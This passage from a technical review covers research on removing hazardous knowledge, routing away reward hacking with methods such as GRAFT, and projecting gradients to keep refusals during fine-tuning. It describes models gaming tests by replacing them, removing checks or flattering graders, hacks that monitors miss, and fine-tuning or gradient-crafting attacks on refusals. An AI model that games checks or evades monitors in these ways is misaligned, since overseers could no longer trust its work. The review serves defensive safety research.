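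The router losses lower the score after deletion by a further 2.5 points, or 5.9 if the new experts are excluded on general text. But they also lower the full model's score, by 3.5 and 4.6 points. The gap between the full and restricted versions is widest with gradient masks alone, at 15.8 points. For a developer who wants to keep the knowledge for authorised users, the router losses seem to add little at this stage. With a single random seed, differences of one or two points could be noise.

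The RMU cleanup has a much larger immediate effect. It lowered the three restricted models' biology scores by another 30.5 to 36.6 points, to between 29.6% and 33.6%. Applying the same cleanup directly to the original models, without relocating or deleting anything, left scores of 33.3% to 48.5%. Right after removal, REX's advantage over the cleanup alone was 3.7 to 14.9 points.

### Whether the removal survives fine-tuning

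The main evidence for REX is that WMDP-Bio scores recovered less than with RMU when Jin and colleagues fine-tuned every model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data. On Qwen3.5, REX's score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while RMU's rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's. REX did worst on Intern-S2, where its score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%, but RMU did far worse there too.

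Jin and colleagues put REX's deleted experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, which is help that the other methods didn't have. When they fine-tuned a version of REX without the experts, its results were considerably worse.

| WMDP-Bio accuracy | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| REX, new experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
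| REX after cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the experts attached | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| REX, fine-tuned without them | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 37.4% | 29.2% |
| RMU, fine-tuned | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

The fairness of the comparison depends on who does the fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tunes a model before releasing it can keep the experts attached during fine-tuning, so 42.8% is a realistic result for that developer. But the developer could also apply RMU after fine-tuning, at the same point that REX deletes its experts, and Jin and colleagues don't test this. If RMU worked as well on fine-tuned models as it did on the original ones, it would match REX on Qwen3.5 and clearly beat it on the other two models.

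People who download the public model don't have the experts, so the version fine-tuned without the experts is the more relevant comparison. It scored 5 to 17 points below RMU on biology, which is an advantage for REX, but a much smaller one than the headline comparison suggests. On the cybersecurity section of WMDP, it was 4 to 5 points better than the best competing method on two models and no better on Gemma 4.

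The table also suggests that, on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning undid the RMU cleanup but left the effect of deleting the experts intact. Fine-tuning these models without the experts returned the score almost exactly to its level before the cleanup. The pattern is less clear on Gemma 4 and in cybersecurity, where the scores stayed well below that level.

Keeping the experts attached prevented much of this recovery, even though the fine-tuning used no labels or gradient masks. The two versions started from the same remaining parameters and trained on the same data in the same order. The absorption hypothesis predicts this difference, because the attached experts already handle biology well. It might also explain why Intern-S2 was the weak case. With its experts back in place after the cleanup, it scored only 61.9%, compared with 80.8% for Qwen3.5, which left more room for improvement from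 recovering knowledge of biology in its remaining parameters.

Jin and colleagues removed the life-science material from their fine-tuning data, so these scores show how much hazardous knowledge returns by accident. Someone who wanted it back would fine-tune the public model on biology, and none of these figures comes from a relearning test of that kind.

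## Routing unwanted behaviour in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a trick that earns reward early in training appears more often in later batches. Removing a behaviour also differs from removing knowledge, because the remaining model still has to act sensibly in situations that the deleted part used to handle.

### A gridworld with two kinds of target

Cloud and colleagues first tried routing in this setting in 2024, with a toy agent on a 5-by-5 grid. Two squares are targets, a Diamond and a Ghost. An episode ends when the agent reaches either target, or after 32 steps. The agent should go to the Diamond, but the developer learns which target it reached only if that target is under oversight. Each target is under oversight with a set probability, such as 1%. The agent can see which targets are under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only when they are.

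The agent's network contains two experts, one for each target, and a gate that mixes their outputs. Both targets earn a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't train the agent to prefer the Diamond. When the agent reaches a target under oversight, the gradient updates only the matching expert, and an extra loss trains the gate to give that expert more weight. Other episodes update the whole network. After training, the researchers set the gate to use only the Diamond expert.

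This agent performed usefully with 1% oversight, and with 5% it did about as well as the other methods did with 30%. One of those methods penalised the agent for reaching a Ghost under oversight and rewarded it for reaching any other target. An agent trained this way learned to avoid those Ghosts and to walk to a Ghost without oversight whenever it was nearer than the Diamond. Another method, which trained only on episodes whose outcome was known, failed when oversight was below 40%. The routed agent rarely headed for a Ghost, but it walked into one that lay on the shortest path to the Diamond.

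*Interpreting Gradient Routing's Scalable Oversight* repeated the experiment with eight runs per method and a stronger baseline. It stopped the penalised agent's training early, keeping the version that did best on labelled episodes held back from training. With 1% oversight, this agent did only a little worse than the routed one. It isn't obvious why this works, since an agent that behaves well only under oversight should also do well on held-back labelled episodes. Training may have ended before the agent learned to use the oversight signal.

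The gridworld also raised a problem for larger models. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, such as finding the shortest path to a Ghost, from the disposition to use it. Harmful and useful behaviour often need the same capabilities, so removing the disposition can make more sense than removing the capability. But after ablation, the rest of the network may have to act in situations it never controlled during training, and further training to repair it could bring the unwanted disposition back.

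### One training step of GRAFT

GRAFT, a method from Ward and colleagues, deals with this problem by training the model in its deployed form throughout. It uses two adapters, each of which adds a small group of neurons to every MLP. For Qwen3-8B, each adapter has 64 neurons per layer, and the two together are about 0.7% of the model's size. The new neurons' output weights start at zero, so they don't change the model's behaviour at first.

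Each training step has five parts:

1. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt with both adapters on, and the reward function scores them.
2. With only the retain adapter on, the model also writes responses in an anchor environment, a similar task that offers no way to cheat.
3. The monitor flags some of the responses from the main task.
4. The algorithm calculates an advantage for every response.
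5. Flagged responses update only the forget adapter, with double weight. Unflagged responses update both adapters, and anchor responses update only the retain adapter.

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. The double weight only has its full effect with the adjusted version of Adam described earlier.

GRAFT also changes the baseline used to compute the advantage. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group. Hacks tend to earn high rewards, which raises that average and leaves the unflagged responses below it. These unflagged responses are the only ones that update the retain adapter on the main task. GRAFT instead subtracts the average reward of the unflagged responses, but still divides by the standard deviation of the whole group. An invented group of four responses shows the difference.

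| Response | Reward | Flagged? | Ordinary advantage | GRAFT advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 1 | yes | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Hack | 1 | yes | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Honest and correct | 1 | no | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Honest and wrong | 0 | no | −1.73 | −1.15 |

The ordinary advantages of the two honest responses add up to −1.15, so on balance training would push the retain adapter away from the responses it learns from. Ward and colleagues found that this made the deployed model less stable. With GRAFT's baseline, the two advantages add up to zero. As a side effect, the only unflagged response in a group has an advantage of zero, so when the model hacks almost every time, the retain adapter learns nothing from a lone correct answer.

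The type of adapter also matters. LoRA, the more common type, separated behaviours less well in Ward and colleagues' tests. LoRA adds a learned change to an existing weight matrix, and the researchers suggest that two LoRA adapters learn similar things because both adjust the same matrix. If each adapter were a full matrix, the prediction would depend only on the sum of the two, and every unflagged response would give both exactly the same gradient.

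### An arithmetic task with an editable test

The main experiment uses Countdown-Code, an environment where Qwen3-8B must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 44, 19 and 35 to reach 98. The model receives a solution file and a test file and returns both. It earns full reward if its solution passes the test it returned, so it can cheat in three ways: replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the check that each number appears exactly once, or switching to an easier problem. The monitor flags every replaced test and nothing else.

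Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 4.7% of responses. With no intervention, it learned to replace the test most of the time, and in two of three runs it became much worse at solving the problems honestly. A reward penalty stopped the model from replacing the test, but the model then removed the number check on about 26% of responses. A developer who knew only about replaced tests would not see this hacking. Changing the size of the penalty made no qualitative difference.

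With GRAFT, the full model replaced the test in up to 38% of responses. Deleting the forget adapter lowered the rate of all hacks to 1.6% on average, lower than before training. Ward and colleagues measured honest ability on a version of the task with no editable files. They report a gain of about 16 percentage points over the starting model, but their reported averages, 60.2% before training and 79.2% after GRAFT, differ by 19 points.

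They tested four other methods:

- Inoculation prompting asks for the hack in the training prompts and drops the request afterwards, so that the model has less need to learn to hack without being asked. It reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, and the model solved fewer problems than with GRAFT.
- Preventative steering adds a vector to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. The vector is the average difference between the activations for hacking and honest responses. Its results had the same two weaknesses.
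- Training only in the anchor environment, a set of LeetCode programming problems, taught no hacking but improved the arithmetic only slightly.
- Training both adapters on every response and then deleting one gave the same solve rate as GRAFT, but about 22% of responses were still hacks. Adding and deleting neurons is therefore not enough without routing.

The comparison doesn't include data filtering, and the averages cover eight runs of GRAFT but only three of each baseline. GRAFT's lead also depends on every prompt allowing a hack. In a variant where only half the prompts did, all methods solved about the same share of problems, and inoculation prompting led to as little hacking as GRAFT. In that variant, the model could practise honest arithmetic on the prompts that didn't allow a hack, whatever it did on the rest.

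To see whether the forget adapter had learned something broader, Ward and colleagues tested the model on LeetCode problems with an editable test. The full model hacked on 39.6% of them, mostly by writing the expected answers into its code, a hack that is not possible in Countdown-Code. The starting model hacked on 11.5%, and the model without the forget adapter on 9.9%. The effect depended on the prompt format, however. In four of five formats that differed more from the training prompts, the full model hacked about as often as the starting model, and deleting the forget adapter only lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

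### Six toy environments

The banana question at the start comes from one of six toy environments in which Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters. In each environment, half of the prompts offer the extra reward for cheating, and a simple feature distinguishes them from the rest.

| Task | Rewarded hack | Form the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | repeating it several times | other words between the repetitions |
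| Add two numbers | intensifiers such as "indeed" | replies without "indeed" |
| Sort a list | copying the list unsorted | commas or other text between the entries |
| Questions about objects | intensifiers | replies with only "indeed" |
| Questions about cities | intensifiers | replies without "indeed" |
| Questions from a boss or a student | flattery | replies without "beautiful" |

Reward penalties and data filtering nearly eliminated the flagged hacks, but both left high rates of unflagged ones. GRAFT produced less hacking than any other method and performed better on the task than the starting model. Before ablation, the full model hacked freely and did not favour the forms of hacking that the monitor misses.

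These runs test routing less cleanly than the Countdown-Code runs. Ward and colleagues had trouble designing separate anchor tasks for such a weak model, so their anchor updates used the same environment with a penalty for flagged responses. The monitor therefore affected the reward for 128 of the 640 responses in each step. In another test, they used the prompts that allow no hacking as anchors. The deployed model still learned no hacking, but its gains on the task may have come from the anchor prompts.

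Without anchor updates, task performance fell to near zero in two of the six environments and below the starting model's in a third. In Countdown-Code, leaving them out made no significant difference, with 77.8% of problems solved and 0.4% hacks. Ward and colleagues suspect that anchors would matter there too if training lasted longer. That would fit the steady drift in the earlier two-parameter example, since the Countdown-Code runs took 200 steps and the toy runs took 500 to 2,000.

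GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a reward penalty. Unflagged responses train both adapters, so some of the useful skill may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed. Performance also suffered on a harder version of the sorting task, in which the prompts no longer made clear where copying would earn a reward. The full model copied every list, so training had no sorted lists to reinforce. GRAFT couldn't fix this because it doesn't change the reward. A penalty did slightly better because it made sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

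Hacking can also persist after ablation. When Ward and colleagues swapped the flagged and unflagged forms in the addition task, the deployed model hacked about 60% of the time. The same swap didn't cause this problem in the questions about cities or the questions from a boss or a student. They attribute the difference to the monitor still catching a substantial share of the hacks in those tasks. The share caught at the start of training can't be the whole explanation, since GRAFT worked on the object questions even though the monitor initially missed 80% of the hacks there. What happens later in training may matter more. The addition task rewards up to three different intensifiers, and most sets of three include "indeed". If the swapped monitor doesn't flag any reply containing that word, it will miss most of the highest-reward replies.

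Random misses did less damage. When the monitor flagged only half, a quarter or a tenth of the hacks it could detect, GRAFT still led to less hacking than a penalty with the same monitor. Even at a tenth, it often led to much less hacking than no intervention. Its task performance was often lower here too.

### Imitating another model's coding sessions

The largest test used supervised training, where the examples are fixed in advance. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on records of stronger models working through multi-step programming tasks. In half of the records, the model had passed by exploiting a weakness in the grading. They labelled a random fifth of these hacked records and used them to train only the forget adapter. The unlabelled records, about 44% of which were hacks, trained both adapters, except for a random 1% that served as anchors even though some of them were hacks.

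They then tested the model on 99 new tasks, prompting it to find exploits instead of solving the tasks properly. The model trained with GRAFT never hacked. The untrained model hacked on roughly 30% of tasks, as did a model trained only on honest records, which is equivalent to perfect filtering. GRAFT matched the perfectly filtered model's rate of correct solutions. When both adapters trained on all the data, the model still hacked on about 80% of tasks after one adapter was deleted.

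Without the special prompt, GRAFT's advantage mostly disappeared. Models hacked on more than about 5% of tasks only when there was no intervention or when the labelled records were filtered out of training. Hacking stayed at or below that level with the other baselines, which included two inoculation prompts, gradient ascent on the labelled records and a separately trained inoculation adapter. Training both adapters without routing also kept hacking below 5%, and it produced more correct solutions than GRAFT.

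Each result comes from a single training run. Zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The score also depends on a language model's judgement of which solutions were hacks. The labels were missing at random, so the experiment doesn't test the systematic blind spots that motivated GRAFT.

GRAFT surprisingly did better than perfect filtering. Keeping hacks out of the retain adapter should at best match training on honest records alone, which gives a hacking rate of around 30%. The retain adapter may have learned to counteract the forget adapter. While the forget adapter made hacking more likely, the honest records would have trained the retain adapter to make it less likely, and this effect would remain after ablation. If so, the hacking rate of zero partly reflects active suppression. A rate of zero may also be undesirable, as Ward and colleagues point out, since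 a model that won't look for exploits when asked is not following its instructions.

### Three explanations for the missing hacks

In GRAFT, unflagged hacks earn full reward and update the retain adapter, so the deployed model could learn them. Ward and colleagues propose three reasons why it might not.

The first explanation is that the model stops exploring. Once it earns full reward with a hack that the monitor flags, it gains nothing by finding another. A penalty removes the reward for the known hack, so the model can gain by finding a new one. This fits Countdown-Code, where unflagged hacks never became common during GRAFT training. But because there were so few unflagged hacks to remove, this experiment provides little evidence about whether routing can remove one that the model has learned. Reduced exploration can't explain the supervised result, where the hacks were in the data from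 the start, or the toy runs in which the full model kept producing unflagged hacks throughout.

The second explanation is inoculation. If the forget adapter already makes unflagged hacks likely, these hacks produce small updates and the retain adapter learns little from them. A fixed forget adapter should then work as well as one that keeps learning. In their supervised experiment, Ward and colleagues used the method from *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*. They trained a forget adapter on the labelled hacks alone, froze it and then trained the retain adapter on the rest. GRAFT did better, which suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter is not the whole explanation.

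However, GRAFT's forget adapter also learns from the unlabelled hacks, so it may simply be a better inoculation. To help settle this, one could freeze GRAFT's trained forget adapter and train a new retain adapter beside it. If the new model hacked as rarely as the original, inoculation would be enough to explain the result.

The third explanation is absorption in the narrow sense, where the forget adapter takes a larger share of each update from an unflagged hack. There is little direct evidence for this in GRAFT. Absorption may have occurred in the supervised run and in the toy environments where unflagged hacks persisted, but none of these experiments distinguishes it from inoculation.

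### When a penalty is enough

Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments in which penalties fail, and they didn't measure how common such environments are. Penalties worked better in *Steering RL Training*, where Qwen3-4B solves LeetCode problems but can also pass by overwriting the function that runs the tests. Without intervention, the trained model overwrote the function on about 79% of problems. A penalty based on perfect labels kept the rate near zero.

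When the researchers made 10% of the labels wrong at random, one of three runs learned to hack, and the average rate was 15%. Penalties based on a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, resulted in no hacking, even though the probe was right only about 80% of the time. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a penalty will work. When errors are random, no hack consistently escapes the penalty, whereas the monitor in Countdown-Code always misses the same two hacks. Inaccurate penalties also punished honest solutions and reduced the model's coding performance.

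Ward and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using some monitors for penalties and others for routing, depending on how much harm would follow if the model learned to evade each one. They tested only rule-based monitors in reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how GRAFT would work with a language model as the judge, which developers are more likely to use in practice.

### Replacing labels with a steering vector

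All these methods need someone to recognise at least some hacks. An experiment from 2026, which Ward and colleagues cite as concurrent work, tried to remove this requirement in the same LeetCode environment. The experimenter wrote about 20 pairs of solutions, each with one honest and one cheating solution, and averaged the difference in the model's activations across the pairs. This average is a steering vector that should point towards cheating, and the experimenter planned to route each new response by how closely it matched the vector.

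It seemed to work at first, but so did a vector made from texts about vampires and werewolves. Both lowered the deployed model's hack rate to zero, compared with 32% without routing. This happened because the experimenter, to save time, had added ready-made cheating solutions to the training batches, while all the honest ones came from the model itself. Almost any meaningful direction could therefore be used to distinguish the two sources.

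With that flaw removed, the vectors were poor classifiers. No vector made without labels scored above 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights precision more than recall. Even a vector fitted to the true labels scored only 0.69, so part of the problem is that a single direction can't separate hacks from honest solutions well enough.

The experimenter then used the vector only to set the starting weights of two LoRA adapters, one pointing towards cheating and the other away from it. Both trained on every response, without routing. The full model hacked on 52.9% of problems, and deleting the adapter that started out pointing towards cheating lowered this to 19.5%.

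A control with the two directions reversed weakens this result. Its deployed model hacked on 22% of problems and solved 15%, compared with 19.5% and 17.2% for the intended version. The tests used only 32 prompts, so these differences are too small to show that the direction mattered. Much of the reduction in hacking may come from deleting half of what the model had learned, regardless of which half.

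## Projecting updates to preserve safety during fine-tuning

Developers mostly use gradient projection to preserve what a model has already learned, such as refusing dangerous requests, while it learns a new task. Unlike gradient routing, projection doesn't set aside part of the network to delete later.

### How harmless data weakens refusals

Several companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. Harmful examples can undo the model's safety training, but ordinary data can weaken it too. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on school mathematics, SQL database queries, or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of new harmful requests that a model answered instead of refusing.

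| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| Mathematics, 5 epochs | 7.6% | 29.4% | 14.5% |
| Mathematics, 20 epochs | 14.5% | 42.0% | 31.6% |
| SQL, 5 epochs | 28.5% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| SQL, 20 epochs | 45.0% | 62.4% | 52.8% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 95.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |

The loss on SQL queries doesn't depend on how the model responds to a request for malware. Training can therefore change the parameters that produce refusals whenever this helps with SQL, and the damage to the model's refusal behavior grows as training continues.

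A common remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the customer's data. In the same tests, this slowed the decline but didn't stop it. After 20 epochs of training on SQL, Llama still answered 38.5% of the harmful requests. The best balance between the safety loss and the task loss also varied by task, so a provider can't choose one setting for every customer.

### Origins in continual learning

Projection comes from continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks and tends to lose its skill at the earlier ones. Gradient episodic memory (GEM) stores a few examples from earlier tasks and uses their gradients to constrain each update, according to *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025). A variant, A-GEM, needs less computation because it compares the new gradient with only the average gradient of the stored examples. Orthogonal gradient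 descent stores gradients instead of examples and removes the part of each new gradient that lies along the stored ones. The number of stored gradients grows with the number of tasks, and *FOGO* (2026) describes this growth as prohibitive for large models.

Researchers in multi-task learning, where a network learns several tasks at once, developed a similar method called PCGrad in 2020. It projects one task's gradient only when that gradient conflicts with another task's.

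All these methods leave the loss function unchanged. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) points out that projection keeps the same minima and changes only how training moves towards them. It also notes that methods that always project work badly when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially. This could matter for a language model because it uses much of the same network to produce SQL queries and refusals.

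### Deriving the projection

Let $g$ be the gradient of the task loss and $s$ the safety gradient, which comes from a loss measured on examples of safe behaviour. For a small step with learning rate $\alpha$, the safety loss $L_s$ changes by approximately

$$L_s(\theta-\alpha g)-L_s(\theta)\approx-\alpha\,(g\cdot s)$$

If the dot product $g\cdot s$ is negative, the step increases the safety loss, and the two gradients are said to conflict. Projection changes $g$ as little as possible while making the dot product zero. The smallest such change is along $s$, because a change at right angles to $s$ has no effect on the dot product. Writing the new gradient as $g'=g-cs$ and requiring $g'\cdot s=0$ gives $c=(g\cdot s)/|s|^2$. The result is the earlier projection formula, written for a direction of any length:

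$$g'=g-\frac{g\cdot s}{|s|^2}\,s$$

Take $g=(2,-3)$ and $s=(1,1)$. Their dot product is −1, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 would increase the safety loss by about 0.1. The squared length of $s$ is 2, so $c=-0.5$ and the projected gradient is $(2.5,-2.5)$. Its dot product with $s$ is zero, so to first order the safety loss doesn't change. The task loses little, because the first-order fall in its loss is proportional to $g\cdot g'=12.5$ instead of $g\cdot g=13$. (The same step would result from adding half the safety loss to the task loss.)

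Methods handle agreeing gradients differently. If $g$ were $(3,2)$, the dot product would be 5, and the ordinary step would decrease both losses. A method that projects only on conflict would leave this gradient unchanged. A method that always projects would reduce it to $(0.5,-0.5)$, which would remove the improvement in safety and about 96% of the progress on the task. Always projecting therefore suits a developer who wants the old behaviour unchanged, while projecting only on conflict suits one who would also accept an improvement.

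### Curvature and Adam

The formula uses the slope of the safety loss at the start of the step, but the slope changes as the parameters move. Suppose that it increases by 0.4 for each unit of distance in the direction of travel. The projected step from the example then raises the safety loss by

$$\tfrac12\times0.1^2\times0.4\times|(2.5,-2.5)|^2=0.025$$

Without projection and with the same curvature, the rise would be about 0.126, so projection prevents about four fifths of it.

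Smaller steps help if the developer recomputes the safety gradient before each one. Ten projected steps with a learning rate of 0.01 would raise the safety loss by about 0.0025 in total, as long as the projected gradient stays about the same length. If the developer reused the original projected gradient, the ten small steps would end where the one large step did, again raising the safety loss by 0.025.

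Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, in which the safety loss rises on each step by at most half the maximum curvature times the squared length of the step. They assume plain gradient descent and an update exactly orthogonal to the gradient of the safety loss, but in their experiments they use AdamW and estimate the safety gradient from one example.

That difference matters because Adam rescales each parameter's step. If it multiplies the two coordinates of the projected gradient by 0.2 and 1, the result is $(0.5,-2.5)$. Its dot product with $s$ is −2, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the safety loss by about 0.2 to first order. Without projection, the same rescaling would turn $(2,-3)$ into $(0.4,-3)$ and raise the loss by 0.26, so projecting before the rescaling prevents less than a quarter of the increase. Projecting after the rescaling turns $(0.4,-3)$ into $(1.7,-1.7)$,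 which removes the entire first-order increase.

Projecting the final update has worked in practice. In *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023), an agent learned six Atari games one after another. The agent forgot earlier games when the researchers projected the gradients before passing them to Adam, so they projected Adam's output instead.

Adam can also cancel a projection that removes only part of a component, just as it would cancel GRAFT's rescaling of gradients. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, measured this effect in a 256-million-parameter language model. Halving the gradient in the protected directions made the effective learning rate in those directions 2.14 times as high as when Adam estimated the gradient's size before the halving, close to the predicted factor of 2.

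They then trained the model on eight kinds of text in turn and measured how far its performance on earlier kinds fell from its best level. This forgetting score was 12.6 without projection, 11.0 with ordinary projection, and 9.1 with GRAFT's repair, which bases the size estimate on the unmodified gradient. But in a harder test, where the gradients of old and new text overlapped more, the repair with a fixed strength scored 14.1, worse than the 13.2 with no protection. Weakening the projection when the overlap was large lowered the score to 9.4.

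### SafeGrad

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, use projection to defend a fine-tuning service against customers who upload harmful examples. The provider keeps 100 trusted examples, harmful prompts with safe responses. At every step, it computes the task gradient on a batch of customer data and the safety gradient on a batch of trusted examples. If they conflict, it projects the task gradient. It then adds the safety gradient, so the full update direction is

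$$g'+\rho\,s$$

with $\rho=1$ by default. SafeGrad therefore trains the model on safety at every step as well as removing conflicts.

Its safety loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the current model and those of a frozen copy of the original, measured on each trusted example. The two models are identical when fine-tuning begins, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and the safety gradient is also zero. The gradient becomes useful only once the model has begun to drift. Adding it to the update then pulls the model back towards its original responses to the trusted prompts.

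The main experiment fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples. Most were film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and 5% to 25% were harmful. A safety classifier then judged the model's responses to 1,000 new harmful prompts. The table shows the share it flagged as unsafe.

| Harmful share of the data | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 51.0% | 53.0% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
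| Trusted examples mixed into the data | 3.1% | 16.7% | 24.2% | 32.7% | 37.5% |
| Safety instruction added only after training | 3.7% | 7.3% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 19.7% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.2% |

SafeGrad's advantage grows with the amount of harmful data. On the film reviews, it lowered the average share of unsafe responses from 53.1% to 2.9% for Llama-3-8B and from 45.5% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Its average accuracy on that task was 93.7%, compared with 94.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. On school mathematics, Gemma solved 66.2% of the problems with SafeGrad and 60.0% without it.

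The experiments don't show how much of this protection comes from projection, because Yi and colleagues didn't test the KL loss without projection, or projection with $\rho$ set to zero. The choice of safety loss does matter. With only 10 trusted examples, 4.6% of responses were unsafe with the KL loss, compared with 31.5% with the ordinary loss on the text of the refusals.

The closest comparison for projection is a version of SafeGrad that uses this ordinary loss with all 100 examples. With 20% harmful data, 11.7% of the model's responses were unsafe, compared with 32.7% when the trusted examples were mixed into the training data. But there were only about a ninth or a tenth as many mixed-in examples as customer examples, while SafeGrad computes a separate safety gradient at every step and gives it equal weight. Mixing in more copies of the trusted examples might have closed some of the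 gap.

Projection also changes the task gradient only slightly in these experiments. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the task and safety gradients, which is 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It was −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 when all the data was harmful. At −0.05, projection removes a component only 5% as long as the gradient. That component could still matter, because −0.05 is much larger in magnitude than the 0.001 or so typical of random directions in a space with a million parameters, and small, consistent changes add up over a thousand steps. A test without projection would show whether the component matters.

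For entirely harmless data, the average cosine was 0.02, which Yi and colleagues interpret as no conflict. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that the gradients of mathematics and SQL data conflicted with the safety gradient on most steps. The average can be near zero even when gradients conflict on individual steps, and the two groups used different models and data. Still, SafeGrad was tested on data that included harmful examples, so the results provide little evidence that it would prevent the damage from harmless data.

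*SafeGrad* used LoRA adapters and AdamW for fine-tuning, and its published algorithm projects the gradient rather than AdamW's final update. A plot in the paper shows the cosine at exactly zero after projection. This holds for the gradient, but not necessarily for the change AdamW makes to the parameters.

SafeGrad is much more resource-intensive than ordinary fine-tuning, partly because the provider has to run a second model to compute the KL loss. Yi and colleagues measured resource use as memory multiplied by time. Ordinary fine-tuning used 7.3 gigabyte-hours, SafeGrad used 27.7, and the version with the ordinary safety loss used 14.4.

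### Safety-preserving fine-tuning from one refusal

Safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), a method from Zhang and colleagues, needs only one safety example, in which the user asks how to bypass safety checks and the assistant declines. SPF recomputes this example's gradient at every step and changes the task gradient only when the two conflict. It never adds the safety gradient to the update, so its results are a cleaner test of projection than SafeGrad's.

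When there is a conflict, SPF removes more than the single direction in the formula above. The gradient of a weight matrix is itself a matrix. Singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple patterns, each of which pairs a direction in the layer's output with a direction in its input, and ranks them by strength. SPF takes the output directions $U_k$ of the $k$ strongest patterns in the safety gradient $G_s$, usually about 10, and removes them from the task gradient $G$:

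$$G'=G-U_kU_k^{\top}G$$

The update then cannot change the layer's output along those directions for any given input. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this blocks 10 × 4,096 dimensions of change instead of one, but still only about 0.24% of the total. It also blocks changes along those directions that would have improved safety.

Zhang and colleagues report the following attack success rates after five epochs with SPF. For comparison, the earlier table gives the rates for ordinary fine-tuning.

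| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| Mathematics | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| SQL | 0.0% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.9% | 24.0% | 12.4% |

Even when all the data was harmful, the models stayed about as safe as before. However, five epochs of 100 examples take only about ten steps at the stated batch size of 64. In another test, the researchers trained Llama on the mathematics and harmful data together. If they used both sets in full, about 1.3% of the examples were harmful. The attack success rate was 97.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.0% with SPF.

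SPF hardly reduced task performance. In the mixed test, Llama solved 84.7% of the mathematics problems with SPF and 84.9% without it. Training took 1.61 GPU-hours with SPF instead of 1.26, an increase of 28%. Raising $k$ to 100 or more slowed training and noticeably lowered mathematical accuracy, with little further gain in safety.

The choice of safety example also mattered. An example about one kind of harm, such as breaking into a wireless network, protected best against that kind and sometimes less well against others. The general example about safety checks worked across categories of harm and did about as well as the average gradient of 64 varied examples.

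More surprisingly, fine-tuning on harmless data with SPF can improve a model's safety as well as preserve it. After learning to write SQL with SPF, Mistral refused far more harmful requests than the original model did. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, also became less effective. The success rate of the jailbreak that worked best on the original Mistral fell from 96.9% to 33.6%.

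Zhang and colleagues suggest that SPF allows updates that happen to improve safety while blocking those that reduce it. Suppose the dot product of the task and safety gradients alternates between +1 and −1. The effects on safety cancel out in ordinary training. SPF keeps the positive steps and blocks the negative ones' effect on safety, so the safety loss falls over time even though the data has nothing to do with safety. This explanation fits the fluctuating gradients they observed, but they could have tested it by also projecting when the gradients agree, which should make the improvement disappear if the explanation is right.

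A model that moves steadily towards refusing may also start to refuse harmless requests. The main experiments don't check for this, since their tests of mathematics, SQL and general knowledge include no innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. A provider would need to test this before relying on SPF, especially since SPF's single safety example teaches a stock refusal.

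Neither SPF nor SafeGrad has been tested against a customer who designs the training data to get around the projection. Such an attacker could look for examples that weaken refusals but whose gradients are at right angles to the safety gradient. SafeGrad's test also favours the method because the harmful training examples, trusted examples and test prompts all come from versions of the same dataset. Both methods only work when the provider runs the training, since someone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune them without projection.

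### Protecting general ability from safety training

Safety training can also make a model worse at other things, an effect known as the alignment tax. To limit this, *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies projection to safety training itself. Its method, OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment), removes from each safety update the directions that would affect general ability.

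It first computes reference gradients on small sets of ordinary data. The main version uses two sets, one of helpful answers and one for truthfulness, with up to 200 examples each. It then makes the two gradients orthogonal by applying the projection formula to one of them. With the resulting directions $u_1$ and $u_2$, each of length 1, the update uses

$$g'_{\text{safe}}=g_{\text{safe}}-(g_{\text{safe}}\cdot u_1)\,u_1-(g_{\text{safe}}\cdot u_2)\,u_2$$

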